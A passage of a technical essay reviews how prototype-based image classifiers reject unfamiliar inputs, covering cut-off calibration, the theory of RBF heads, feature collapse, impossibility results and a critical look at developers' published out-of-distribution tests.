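When foreign inputs are rare, even a poor detector leaves few of them among the accepted images, and the main burden is false alarms. A clinic where 1% of scans are of the wrong kind would have to recheck 495 good scans to catch 90 bad ones with the better detector, or 35 with the worse one. Even a detector with an FPR95 of 0% would raise about five false alarms for every real one, because the 95% level still rejects 5% of good scans. If the detector separated good and foreign scans perfectly, the clinic could lower the cut-off and eliminate the false alarms, but it would have to test on foreign scans to know this.

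If 30% of inputs are foreign and the FPR95 is 65%, more than a fifth of the accepted inputs are foreign, and the network assigns each of them to a class it cannot belong to. A user who sees only the accepted predictions would have no sign of this. It may well be worth rejecting 10% or 20% of familiar inputs if that stops most of the foreign ones.

### Calibrating on separate images

The simplest improvement is to use separate sets of images to train the network, set the cut-offs, and measure how many familiar images pass. Software for abstaining classifiers already recommends this. The documentation of xpectra, a Python library, requires a held-out set that neither the classifier nor the OOD score was trained on, and seapig, a library for accepting or rejecting individual predictions, calibrates its thresholds on an independent validation set. For a dataset like the birds, however, splitting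 the 29 test images per species leaves only 14 or 15 to set each cut-off.

Conformal methods correct for the small number of calibration images. They assume only that new familiar images and the calibration images come from the same source in no particular order. A new familiar image's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks when placed among the n calibration scores. If the cut-off is the k-th lowest calibration score, the chance of rejecting a new familiar image is at most k/(n + 1). To keep this chance at or below 5%, k should be the largest whole number no greater than 0.05(n + 1).

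With 99 images, this gives the fifth-lowest score as the cut-off, the same as the ordinary rule. With 29 images, it gives the lowest score, whereas the ordinary rule gives the second-lowest. With fewer than 19 images, no cut-off taken from the scores provides the guarantee. Halving the bird test set would therefore leave too few images of a typical species for a separate 95% guarantee, and one would have to pool species or collect more photographs.

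Meeting the guarantee can let more unfamiliar images through. For the twenty sparrows, k is 1, so the cut-off drops from 6.4 to 2.1 and seven of the ten cars pass instead of two. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular cut-off may still reject more than 5% of familiar images. Because it covers only familiar images, conformal calibration makes the 95% in FPR95 trustworthy without ensuring a low false positive rate. If the clinic buys a new scanner, the assumption behind the guarantee may fail even for familiar scans.

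### Setting the cut-off by cost

A 95% target treats all rejections of familiar images as equally bad, although rejecting an image that the network would have misclassified does no harm. Franc, Paplham and Prusa, in *SCOD*, combine both kinds of mistake in one objective. The user sets a minimum share T of familiar inputs to accept, such as 95%, and a weight α between 0 and 1 for the cost of accepting foreign inputs. The best rule then minimises

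(1 − α) × error rate on accepted familiar inputs + α × share of foreign inputs accepted

They prove that the best rule rejects an input when the following score is too high:

rejection score = r + (αT / (1 − α)) × g

Here r is the expected error of the classifier's answer if the input is familiar, and g is how many times as probable the input is under the foreign distribution as under the familiar one. With α at 0.5 and T at 95%, the multiplier on g is 0.95. A blurry sparrow with a 30% risk of error and a g of 0.1 scores about 0.4. A car that the classifier confidently calls a gull, with a 2% risk of error and a g of 3, scores about 2.9. A cut-off between these scores keeps the sparrow and rejects the car, whereas a rule based only on the classifier's confidence would reject the sparrow before the car.

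In one test, Franc and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar data and similar-looking images as the foreign data. They set α to 0.5 and accepted 90% of familiar inputs. The combined score had a loss of 13.9, compared with 15.1 for g alone and 45.3 for r alone, so most of the benefit came from g, which estimates how foreign an input is.

That estimate is hard to get from familiar images. Franc and colleagues prove that no method trained only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best rule for every foreign distribution. Their method also uses unlabelled inputs recorded in deployment, which are a mixture of familiar and foreign. It trains a second classifier to distinguish these inputs from the familiar training data, derives g from the classifier's output, and sets the final cut-off on familiar data to reach the required acceptance rate. A clinic could do this with a few months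 of stored scans, without labelling the foreign ones.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form and note that it amounts to a confidence cut-off that varies from input to input. Suppose their formula assigns a penalty of 0.2 to rejecting a familiar input and 0.1 to accepting a foreign one, which leaves 0.7 for misclassifying a familiar input. An input with a g of 0.1 then needs a top class probability of at least 73% to be accepted, and an input with a g of 1 needs 86%. With a g of 3, the rule rejects the input however confident the classifier is.

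They limit the total share of inputs rejected, whereas Franc and colleagues require a minimum share of familiar inputs to be accepted. A total limit suits a clinic whose staff can recheck only so many scans, but it makes the result depend on the share of scans that are unfamiliar. If staff can recheck 500 of 10,000 scans and 100 are unfamiliar, a good detector could reject all 100. If 3,000 are unfamiliar, even a perfect detector will accept at least 2,500 of them.

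## What theory guarantees about inputs far from every prototype

A cut-off works only if unfamiliar images score lower than familiar ones. Many prototype networks use a similarity that shrinks towards zero with distance, which gives a mathematical reason to expect low scores far from every prototype. However, these networks measure distance between latent features, and a deep backbone can place a photograph of a car very close to a bird prototype.

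### The link to RBF networks

A radial basis function (RBF) is a similarity that depends only on the distance to a fixed point. A common choice is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance and γ sets how fast the similarity falls. An RBF network computes class scores as weighted sums of such similarities.

Saralajew and colleagues point out that most prototype networks end in an RBF head, with the prototypes as its fixed points. Eight of the 13 earlier designs they compare, including ProtoPNet, can use an RBF similarity. They attribute the good OOD detection of such networks to this head, citing a theorem about inputs far from the prototypes.

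### A calculation with two prototypes

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, a ReLU network's softmax share for the leading class approaches 100%. ReLU networks are a common type of network whose layers replace negative values with zero. They divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. An input that keeps growing eventually stays in one region, where the class scores move steadily apart. The proof requires the mild condition that no two classes have the same slopes in a region.

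An RBF network does the opposite. Suppose the latent space is a line, with a sparrow prototype at −2 and a gull prototype at 2. Each class gives its own prototype a weight of 10 and the other a weight of 0, and γ is 1. For comparison, a linear head gives an input at position z a gull score of 2z and a sparrow score of −2z.

| Position | Distance to gull prototype | RBF gull score | Gull share, RBF head | Gull share, linear head |
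|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.79 | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.68 | 97.5% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.18 | 54.6% | over 99.99% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.000001 | 50.0% | over 99.99% |

The RBF sparrow score is almost zero in every row. As an input moves away from both prototypes, the linear head becomes more confident, while the RBF head's shares become more equal.

Hein and colleagues also calculate how far is far enough. With K classes, every share is within ε of an even split if the squared distance to the nearest prototype is at least

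(1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here A is the largest difference between the weights of any two classes, summed over all prototypes. In the example A is 20, so a squared distance of 6.9 is enough to keep both shares between 49% and 51%. Weights ten times as large would raise the required squared distance only to 9.2.

At position 6 both scores before softmax are practically zero, so the head would support zero-score abstention as well as a cut-off.

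Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem for ReLU networks relies on scaling an input up indefinitely, which is impossible for images because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an ordinary classifier will be confident about a photograph of a car.

### ProtoPNet's similarity falls more slowly

ProtoPNet uses a logarithmic similarity function instead of an exponential one. At large distances d, the similarity is close to 1/d², so ten times the distance gives about a hundredth of the similarity. At a squared distance of 9, the similarity is 0.105, compared with 0.0001 for exp(−d²).

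Hein and colleagues' argument also applies to the logarithmic similarity, but it requires much larger distances. The two-prototype example would need a squared distance of about 1,010 instead of 6.9. ProtoPNet cannot reach this distance. Each patch has 128 latent numbers, and the last convolutional layer keeps each one between 0 and 1, so the squared distance is at most 128.

A looser target can be met with 200 bird species. If each species' score depends only on its own ten prototypes, each with a weight of 1, then no species can get a share above 1% when all squared distances between patches and prototypes are at least 29. But for an image of a car, all 49 patches would have to be this far from all 2,000 prototypes.

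What counts as "far" from a prototype depends on the similarity measure. Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, warn that ProtoPNet's similarity works less well in spaces with many dimensions, where all points are distant from one another. Some newer networks use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two feature vectors, not their length. An unfamiliar patch therefore matches a prototype perfectly if their feature vectors point in the same direction, even if the distance between them is large.

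### Feature collapse

The RBF theorem concerns distances in the space where the head measures them, which is image space for a shallow network that works directly on pixels and latent space for a deep network. The theorem does not specify where a deep network's backbone maps an unfamiliar image. Hein and colleagues call a similar guarantee for neural networks "a very important open problem".

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, put an RBF head on a deep backbone. Their method, DUQ, has one learned point per class and treats the distance to the nearest point as uncertainty. Training pulls each image towards the point for its class and pushes it away from the others, but no part of this objective determines where foreign images go. The backbone may give them the same features as familiar images, which van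 Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse.

They illustrate the problem with data with two measurements, only the first of which determines the class. A network can ignore the second measurement without losing accuracy. It then gives (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), even if the second measurement stayed near zero in training. Whether a detector should flag this input depends on what the second measurement is, since an extreme medical value deserves attention and the temperature on a distant planet does not.

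Their experiments show that an RBF head alone can be worse than an ordinary softmax classifier at detecting foreign images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as the foreign images. The RBF head had an AUROC of 0.861, and the softmax classifier had 0.906. Adding a training penalty against feature collapse raised DUQ's AUROC to 0.927. On the simpler task of telling pictures of clothing from handwritten digits, the RBF head reached 0.948 without the penalty, compared with 0.843 for softmax.

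### Keeping different images apart

The penalty in DUQ measures how quickly the sum of the class similarities changes when the pixels change:

penalty = λ × (squared length of the gradient − 1)²

The penalty discourages both very fast and very slow changes. Penalising only fast changes did not work, because a backbone can satisfy that penalty by giving every image the same features. The full penalty reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2% and made each training pass take almost four times as long.

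Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative. At each image, the penalty controls change in only one direction and leaves the perpendicular directions unconstrained, so collapse remains mathematically possible. The penalty can also make training difficult. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with this penalty failed to produce a reasonable ResNet50 model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have more classes than CIFAR-10. The paper instead uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

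*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes the aim as a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps the distance between two images' features between a lower and an upper multiple of the distance between the images. The lower limit prevents collapse. With a lower multiple of 0.1, images 50 units apart would have features at least 5 units apart. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, still uses the gradient penalty for DUQ. For a related method, it satisfies the constraint approximately by combining spectral normalisation with residual connections, which pass a layer's input on alongside its output.

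A backbone like ProtoPNet's cannot satisfy the constraint exactly for all possible images. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, while ProtoPNet's feature grid has at most 25,088. Any continuous function that maps all such images to that many features must give some different images identical features.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of unfamiliarity. Moving a bird slightly to the left changes many pixels, and a good classifier should ignore most of that change. Latent distance could also make a familiar bird seem unfamiliar just because someone saved the photograph as a JPEG. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that ordinary JPEG compression can drastically lower ProtoPNet's similarity between patches that look alike to people.

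### Training on one kind of image

Collapse may be especially likely when all the training images are of one kind. In a set of chest X-rays, the features that identify an image as an X-ray do not help distinguish diseases, because every image has them. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a classifier which keeps only the information needed for its labels will discard such features completely, assuming they are statistically independent of the features that determine the class.

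Real networks do not compress information this thoroughly, so the collapse is usually partial. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet on several datasets, each containing one kind of image. At the 95% cut-off, it accepted 38.9% of images of other kinds and 61.8% of images from new classes of the same kind. Accepting 38.9% is poor for such easy cases, but it is well below the 95% expected by chance, so the network must have kept some information about the kind of image.

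A general-purpose image model that they did not fine-tune showed the opposite pattern. It accepted only 0.9% of images of other kinds, but 79.7% of images from new classes. Their remedy is to filter images with this model first, then apply an ordinary OOD detector to the classifier's own features. The same filter could protect a prototype network, but the prototypes would not explain why the filter rejected an image.

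Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that more varied training classes do not solve the problem. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats.

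They also found that detectors use many irrelevant features. Using the foreign dataset to select the most useful ones raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best features for one foreign dataset could make detection worse on another, so a developer who doesn't know what foreign images to expect cannot reliably select features this way.

### When a class's prototypes merge

Prototypes can also collapse, which is a separate problem from feature collapse. Late in training, the features of each class tend to converge on their average (neural collapse). *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pulls all the prototypes of a class towards the same point. The paper's aim is to prevent redundant explanations, but merged prototypes could also make stray matches more harmful. A car patch that resembled one of ten identical prototypes would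 match all ten and add ten times as much to the class score as a single match would.

Their solution forces the prototypes of each class to be perpendicular to one another, which keeps them distinct. It also measures similarity by the squared length of the feature vector's projection onto the prototypes instead of by distance, so doubling a patch's feature vector quadruples its similarity. Similarity therefore no longer fades with distance as it does in an RBF network, and an unfamiliar patch with large feature values could score very highly.

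### Why the argument does not cover PIP-Net

PIP-Net applies softmax to each patch's responses instead of using an RBF head, so every patch has to match some prototype. Larger responses also make the match stronger, which is closer to what Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks than to how an RBF network behaves.

Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on PIP-Net's published results instead. The evidence for PIP-Net is therefore experimental, and the theorem would not explain those results even if others reproduced them.

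The theorem also doesn't cover Saralajew and colleagues' main deep network, which replaces PIP-Net's last layer but keeps its softmax similarity. They could not reliably train networks with exponential similarities on a deep backbone.

### Robustness guarantees for shallow networks

Saralajew and colleagues also prove how far one can move a correctly classified input before its class might change. In the simplest case, the similarity is exp(−d/σ), where σ sets how slowly it falls, and each class has non-negative weights that sum to one. Moving the input by a distance s changes its distance to any prototype by at most s. Each similarity therefore shrinks or grows by a factor of at most exp(s/σ). The prediction cannot change as long as

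s < (σ/2) × log(score of the correct class / highest other score)

With σ at 1 and scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the input can move by up to 1.04 in any direction.

Such guarantees can be much weaker than a network's measured robustness. Saralajew and colleagues trained a shallow network for robustness on handwritten digits, and it classified 87.8% of the test images correctly. When they attacked it with changes of up to size 1, it classified 62.8% correctly, but the formula guaranteed only 15.2%. An older prototype classifier, GLVQ, had a lower accuracy of 80.5% but a higher guaranteed accuracy of 32.3%.

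These guarantees cover small changes to familiar inputs, so they do not imply that a network will reject an unfamiliar input such as a car. In a deep network, they also apply only to changes in the latent space, and a small change to the pixels may cause a large change there.

### What familiar images alone cannot teach

Even a perfect backbone would not make a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs possible, because the impossibility result of Franc and colleagues applies to any method that learns only from familiar data and can choose between at least two rules for accepting inputs.

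For example, suppose half of the familiar photographs show birds in trees and half show birds on water. A rule's loss is 0.3 times the share of familiar photographs it rejects plus 0.7 times the share of foreign photographs it accepts. In one deployment, the foreign photographs are indistinguishable from the tree photographs, and in another from the water photographs.

The best rule in the first deployment rejects everything that looks like a tree photograph and has a loss of 0.15. The same rule has a loss of 0.85 in the second deployment, because it accepts every foreign photograph there. Rejecting everything gives a loss of 0.30 in both. The training photographs are the same in both deployments, so collecting more of them cannot help in choosing a rule.

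In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no universal detection method exists when familiar and foreign inputs overlap, whether performance is measured by errors at a cut-off or by AUROC. Under certain conditions, no such method exists even without overlap for any family of rules of limited complexity, which usually includes networks of a fixed size.

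Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that allowing rules of unlimited complexity does not help, because foreign inputs could lie in the gaps between any finite set of training examples, however small the gaps.

### What remains possible

Theory gives better guarantees when the minimum distance between familiar and foreign inputs is known. Garov and Chaudhuri analyse a rule that accepts an input only if it lies within this distance of a training example. The rule never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. It works much like a prototype network in which every training image is a prototype.

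However, the amount of data required could be enormous. Dividing a ten-dimensional cube into cells a tenth as wide produces ten billion cells, and images have far more than ten dimensions. Latent features reduce the number of dimensions, but the minimum distance must then hold in the latent space, where feature collapse can eliminate it.

The impossibility theorems show that no detector that learns only from familiar images can be guaranteed to work against every kind of foreign image. Such a detector can still work well on a particular foreign dataset. The theorems do not apply to methods that learn from foreign examples or from unlabelled images collected in use.

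These results also do not explain why a network trained on X-rays might fail to reject bird photographs. Fang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is learnable when foreign images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, as bird photographs differ from X-rays. Checking whether an image is in colour would be enough to detect most of the bird photographs.

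## Tests by the models' own developers

Few designers of prototype networks have published tests on unfamiliar images. Saralajew and colleagues reviewed 13 earlier designs and named four whose developers reported some form of rejection: HPnet, ProtoAttend, PIP-Net and the original Classification-by-Components network. They concluded that prototype networks are suitable for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. But the four tests differ greatly in difficulty, and HPnet did no better than chance on one of the hardest when it used a simple cut-off.

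### HPnet and new kinds of vehicle

Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, extended ProtoPNet to a taxonomy. Their network, HPnet, classifies a picture in stages, for example first as a vehicle and then as an ambulance. Each branching point has its own prototypes. One prototype responded to the wheels of both pickups and sports cars, which helped identify vehicles in general, while others distinguished ambulances from pickups. If HPnet was not trained on forklifts, it should classify one as a vehicle of an unknown kind.

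Hase and colleagues trained HPnet on 15 ImageNet classes and held out 15 others from the same broad categories. In the vehicle category, the training classes were ambulances, pickups and sports cars, and the held-out classes were cabs, forklifts, tractors and mountain bikes. They trained the backbone, an older standard image network called VGG-16, from scratch because pretraining on ImageNet would have included the held-out classes.

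HPnet put 62.2% of the new images in the right broad category, compared with about 17% for random guessing. An ordinary VGG-16 classifier scored 62.3% when the researchers added up its probabilities for the classes in each category. On familiar classes, HPnet chose the right category 93.6% of the time. The prototypes made HPnet's decisions easier to inspect without reducing accuracy, but they did not help it categorize new objects.

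HPnet made some of its mistakes with high confidence. It recognised only 53% of revolvers as weapons, and it gave one revolver a 99.2% probability of being an everyday object. That revolver's best match with an everyday-object prototype had a similarity of 1.61. Under HPnet's formula, this corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.25, in a latent space where squared distances can reach 32. The backbone had placed part of an unfamiliar object very close to a prototype, so the low scores expected in theory for inputs far from every prototype did not occur.

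HPnet also has to decide whether a vehicle is of a familiar kind. Hase and colleagues fitted a separate detector for this at each branching point and combined its output with the network's own:

P(new kind of vehicle) = P(vehicle) × P(new kind, given that it is a vehicle)

For one forklift, the network gave a probability of 0.999 for the first term and the detector gave 0.76 for the second, so the combined probability was about 0.76.

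The developers fitted the vehicle detector on the familiar vehicles and three of the four new kinds, then tested it on the fourth. They repeated this with each new kind left out in turn. Half of the test images were familiar, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A cut-off on the highest class probability was right only 52% of the time. Two simple classifiers that used the class scores before softmax, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, were right about 75% of the time.

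This gap fits the earlier argument that softmax discards the absolute strength of the evidence. But a fitted classifier can also learn which combinations of scores are typical of new objects, so the gap does not show that new objects had low scores overall. The 75% result also depended on examples of other new classes, which a developer may not have.

Hase and colleagues repeated the test with networks that were also trained on random noise. For the noise images, the training objective rewarded an even spread of probabilities over the classes, a technique from Hein and colleagues. The detectors' accuracy fell by about one point, so the noise training apparently did not make HPnet less confident when classifying images of tractors.

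To describe a forklift correctly, the system must both recognise it as a vehicle and detect that it is new. HPnet recognised 61% of forklifts as vehicles, and the logistic detector separated familiar from new vehicles with 69% accuracy. If the two kinds of error were independent and the detector were equally accurate on both groups, the system would label only about 42% of forklifts as new vehicles.

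Hase and colleagues say their detection results are consistent with earlier findings for other image classifiers. They did not fit the same detectors to the ordinary VGG-16, so their experiment cannot show whether prototypes made new classes easier or harder to detect.

### PIP-Net on birds, cars and pets

Nauta and colleagues tested PIP-Net on images that differed much more from the training data. They trained separate models on cats and dogs, on birds and on cars, then tested each model on the other two datasets. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images each model accepted with class-specific cut-offs at the 95% level.

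| Trained on | Cats and dogs accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

The average is about 6%, compared with the 95% expected by chance. In the worst case, the cat and dog model would accept about 750 of the 5,794 bird test photographs.

The two animal models rejected almost all cars but were less reliable on other animals. This makes sense, because a bird and a cat both have eyes and may both be sitting on grass. Resemblance cannot explain why the car model accepted 7.8% of birds while the bird model accepted only 1.1% of cars, since it is the same in both directions. The cut-offs may account for some of the difference, because a model whose familiar images vary widely in score needs lower cut-offs to accept 95% of them.

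Pretrained backbones may have made the test easier. Nauta and colleagues started from pretrained versions of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, which are usually trained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many dogs, birds and cars, so the backbone probably had distinct features for cars before it was trained to distinguish bird species. Hase and colleagues avoided this advantage by training from scratch. Pretraining is a legitimate way to improve a detector, but it makes good results on cars weaker evidence of how the detector would handle kinds of images absent from the pretraining data.

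The paper gives a single figure for each pair of datasets, without the variation between training runs that it reports for accuracy. It also doesn't identify which of the two backbones produced these figures, although prototype consistency differed greatly between them. Most importantly, the table has no baseline, so readers can't tell whether an ordinary classifier with the same pretrained backbone and a cut-off on its softmax probability would have accepted more or fewer of the foreign images.

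Nauta and colleagues also write that their findings confirm earlier work in which sparse weights improved OOD detection. The table does not compare PIP-Net with a version that kept more of its weights, so it cannot confirm that effect.

The PIP-Net paper illustrates zero-score abstention separately, with predictions from the model trained on cats and dogs. The pictures show which prototypes the model found and where. These examples, and others in the supplement, demonstrate that PIP-Net can abstain on some unfamiliar images, but the supplement does not report how often it does.

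### MGProto and the probability of an image

*Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (2023) introduced MGProto, a network with a score designed to detect unfamiliar images. MGProto replaces ProtoPNet's point prototypes with Gaussian distributions, which have a spread as well as a centre. It uses these distributions together to estimate p(x), the probability density of an image's features under the training data, and rejects the image if p(x) falls below a cut-off.

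The spread matters because some parts of a bird vary more than others. Suppose the features for a red crown have a standard deviation of 2 and those for a yellow bill have a standard deviation of 0.5. A patch at a distance of 3 from the crown's centre has about a third of the maximum density, while a patch at the same distance from the bill's centre has less than a ten-millionth. A point prototype with a fixed similarity function would give both patches the same similarity score.

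MGProto's OOD tests use the same six pairs of datasets as PIP-Net's, with ResNet50 as the backbone. A further test on CIFAR-10 uses the smaller ResNet-18 and compares MGProto with 12 specialised OOD detectors. The paper reports state-of-the-art OOD detection. MGProto's developer tests are more informative than PIP-Net's because PIP-Net's table doesn't include specialised detectors.

Success with p(x) does not imply that PIP-Net's class scores fall to zero on unfamiliar images, because p(x) measures how typical an image is of the training data as a whole, whereas PIP-Net adds up weighted evidence for each class. Feature collapse also remains a risk.

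### ProtoAttend and agreement between examples

*ProtoAttend* (Arik and Pfister, 2020) uses whole training examples as prototypes. The network compares an input with a large set of training images and gives each image a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Its confidence is the total weight of the examples that have the predicted label. If it predicts "ship" based on two ships with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a truck with a weight of 0.2, its confidence is 0.8.

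This score measures whether the examples agree, and they can agree without being similar to the input. The weights must add up to one even when the input is a photograph of a house number. If most of the weight falls on ships, the network will classify the house number as a ship with high confidence. PIP-Net has a similar problem at each patch.

Arik and Pfister trained ProtoAttend on CIFAR-10, used photographs of house numbers as the foreign images, and obtained an AUROC of 0.838. They plot this result against the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel and describe it as on par with the best methods at the time. On the same two datasets, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 0.906 for an ordinary softmax classifier. The networks and training differed, so the lower score does not prove that ProtoAttend is worse, but it is not strong evidence for using prototypes.

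In a second test, the developers trained the network on pictures of clothing. Its confidence fell as the test pictures became less familiar, dropping when the developers rotated them and dropping further when they used pictures from other datasets.

The OOD tests used a version of ProtoAttend that is difficult to interpret, while the good explanations came from a sparser version. The version in the OOD tests distributes its weights with softmax, which never gives a training image a weight of exactly zero. On CIFAR-10, a typical decision by a softmax network needed 1,453 training images to account for 90% of the weight. The sparser version needed only 14, few enough for a person to look at. The network in the CIFAR-10 OOD test also had an extra training term that rewards agreement, which may have changed the number of images it relied on.

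### ProtoDistVAE and reconstructed images

*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoDistVAE, a network with a second check for unfamiliar images that land close to a prototype. The network compresses an image into a point in the latent space, classifies it by the nearest prototype, and then reconstructs the image from that point. Since it has learned to reconstruct only familiar images, it should reconstruct an unfamiliar one poorly, even if the image's point is close to a prototype. The network can also turn its prototypes into images that people can look at.

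The out-of-distribution (OOD) score uses two measurements. One compares the image's distance to the prototype of the predicted class with its distances to all the prototypes, and the other measures the difference between the image and its reconstruction. Orglmeister and colleagues put both on the same scale and take the larger one, so a high value on either is enough to mark an image as unfamiliar.

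ProtoDistVAE's developers compared it with eight other methods on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table shows AUROCs for ProtoDistVAE and one of these methods, a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the closest training images.

| Familiar images | ProtoDistVAE, near OOD | Nearest neighbour, near OOD | ProtoDistVAE, far OOD | Nearest neighbour, far OOD |
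|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.999 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.653 | 0.799 | 0.742 | 0.822 |
| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.980 |

ProtoDistVAE was the best method on handwritten digits, but the nearest-neighbour detector beat it on all three photo datasets. Orglmeister and colleagues describe its performance on CIFAR-10 as on par with other methods. This is fair for far out-of-distribution (OOD) images, but seven of the eight other methods did better on near OOD images. The other methods' results came from the benchmark, so differences in the underlying networks and training may explain some of the gap.

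ProtoDistVAE also classified familiar photographs poorly, with 48.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 compared with 77.1% for the classifier used by the nearest-neighbour detector. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that classifying images and estimating where familiar images lie interfere with each other when both use the same latent space, and that large, detailed images are harder to reconstruct.

Another experiment used a score based only on the distances to prototypes. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the AUROC for far OOD images was 0.707, 0.786 or 0.501, depending on the number of dimensions in the latent space. An earlier design, ProtoVAE, scored as low as 0.307, which means that it usually rated OOD images as more familiar than ImageNet images. A developer with no OOD images to test on could easily choose a number of dimensions at which the prototype distances are useless for OOD detection.

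The last test used data from a real application, video from a camera on a commuter train. An automatic system selected regions that might show trains or people, and a manual check found that 5,001 of them showed neither. Orglmeister and colleagues trained ProtoDistVAE on about 10,000 images of trains and people and tested whether it would flag these false detections. The AUROC was 0.879, or 0.888 with a different distance score.

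ProtoDistVAE and PixMix, a method that mixes fractal patterns into the training images, did best on the railway data. For this data, Orglmeister and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, using the benchmark's settings. They attribute ProtoDistVAE's success to the uniformity of the images, which show trains and people from similar angles and in similar weather and lighting.

The comparison may slightly favour the developers' own network. They gave reconstruction 100 times its usual weight in training to improve OOD detection, and reserved all the false detections for the test. If they used test results to choose this weight or to choose between the two distance scores, the AUROC would be somewhat too high.

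### Designs without rejection figures

In *Classification-by-Components*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) call their initial results on outlier detection promising. The main paper gives no rejection figures and refers to the supplement for these results. Their network, the original CBC, gives each class a score between 0 and 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so in principle all of them could be low for an unfamiliar image.

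But the original CBC also counts missing parts as evidence. For each class, it computes

score = (weight of required parts found + weight of forbidden parts not found) / total weight of both

In an ImageNet version with 5,000 learned parts, an average class had about 5 strongly required parts and 2,782 strongly forbidden ones. As a rough illustration, suppose only these parts counted and all had equal weight. An image in which the network found no parts would score 2,782 / 2,787, or 99.8%, for every class, while a perfect example of a class would score 100%. Actual scores also depend on the other parts and on partial matches, but when a network relies so heavily on parts being absent, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images may be too close to separate easily with a cut-off.

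Not all recent prototype networks are designed to reject unfamiliar inputs. *ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, 2026) is designed to learn prototypes that classify accurately, are diverse and represent the training data faithfully. It models the latent space as a mixture of Gaussians, so one could reject inputs below a density threshold, as in MGProto.

### New classes and missing baselines

The developers' results on photographs were weakest when the foreign images showed new classes of a familiar type. HPnet's probability cut-off performed close to chance. When Orglmeister and colleagues trained ProtoDistVAE on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other four, its AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.869 for the nearest-neighbour detector. With 20 familiar classes from TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, ProtoDistVAE scored 0.624 and the nearest-neighbour detector 0.741.

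Nauta and colleagues did not test PIP-Net on unfamiliar classes of the same type as those in its training data. They could have trained it on 150 of the 200 bird species and tested whether it abstained on the other 50. A bird identification app is far more likely to receive a photo of a species missing from its training data than a photo of a car, and that bird's head and wings could easily match prototypes learned from other species.

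A fair test of whether prototypes help would also apply a standard detector to an ordinary classifier with the same backbone and training images. Hase and colleagues made such a comparison for broad categories and found no advantage for prototypes. If an ordinary classifier with PIP-Net's backbone also accepted about 6% of foreign images, PIP-Net would still offer better explanations, but its prototypes would not have improved rejection.

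A model's developers know how to train it properly, while an outsider who gets a worse result may have made a mistake. But developers also choose the datasets and settings, and they may leave out a test that goes badly. Saralajew and colleagues credit only four of the 13 earlier designs with rejection results. It is unclear how many of the other nine designs' developers ran such a test and did not publish it.

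Despite these problems, PIP-Net's published figures are unlikely to be a statistical accident. Even the highest, 12.9%, has a sampling error of about one percentage point, since it was measured on 5,794 bird photographs. The small number of familiar images used to set each cut-off could shift the results somewhat, but not from 95% to 13%. The class scores of Nauta and colleagues' models were therefore a good indicator of whether a photograph was familiar, and threshold rejection worked well on these datasets. This evidence covers only models trained on everyday photographs, whereas Baniecki and Biecek's failed reproduction used models trained on medical images.

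## An independent test on medical images

Baniecki and Biecek's paper is mainly about attacks on interpretable networks. They trained PIP-Nets on medical images to see whether a hidden mark in a picture could change the diagnosis, and they also showed the networks photographs of birds. On average, the networks accepted about 65% of the bird photographs as familiar, and they never abstained. These results challenge both threshold rejection, which had worked well in PIP-Net's published tests, and zero-score abstention, which had been supported only by examples.

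### The networks and the images

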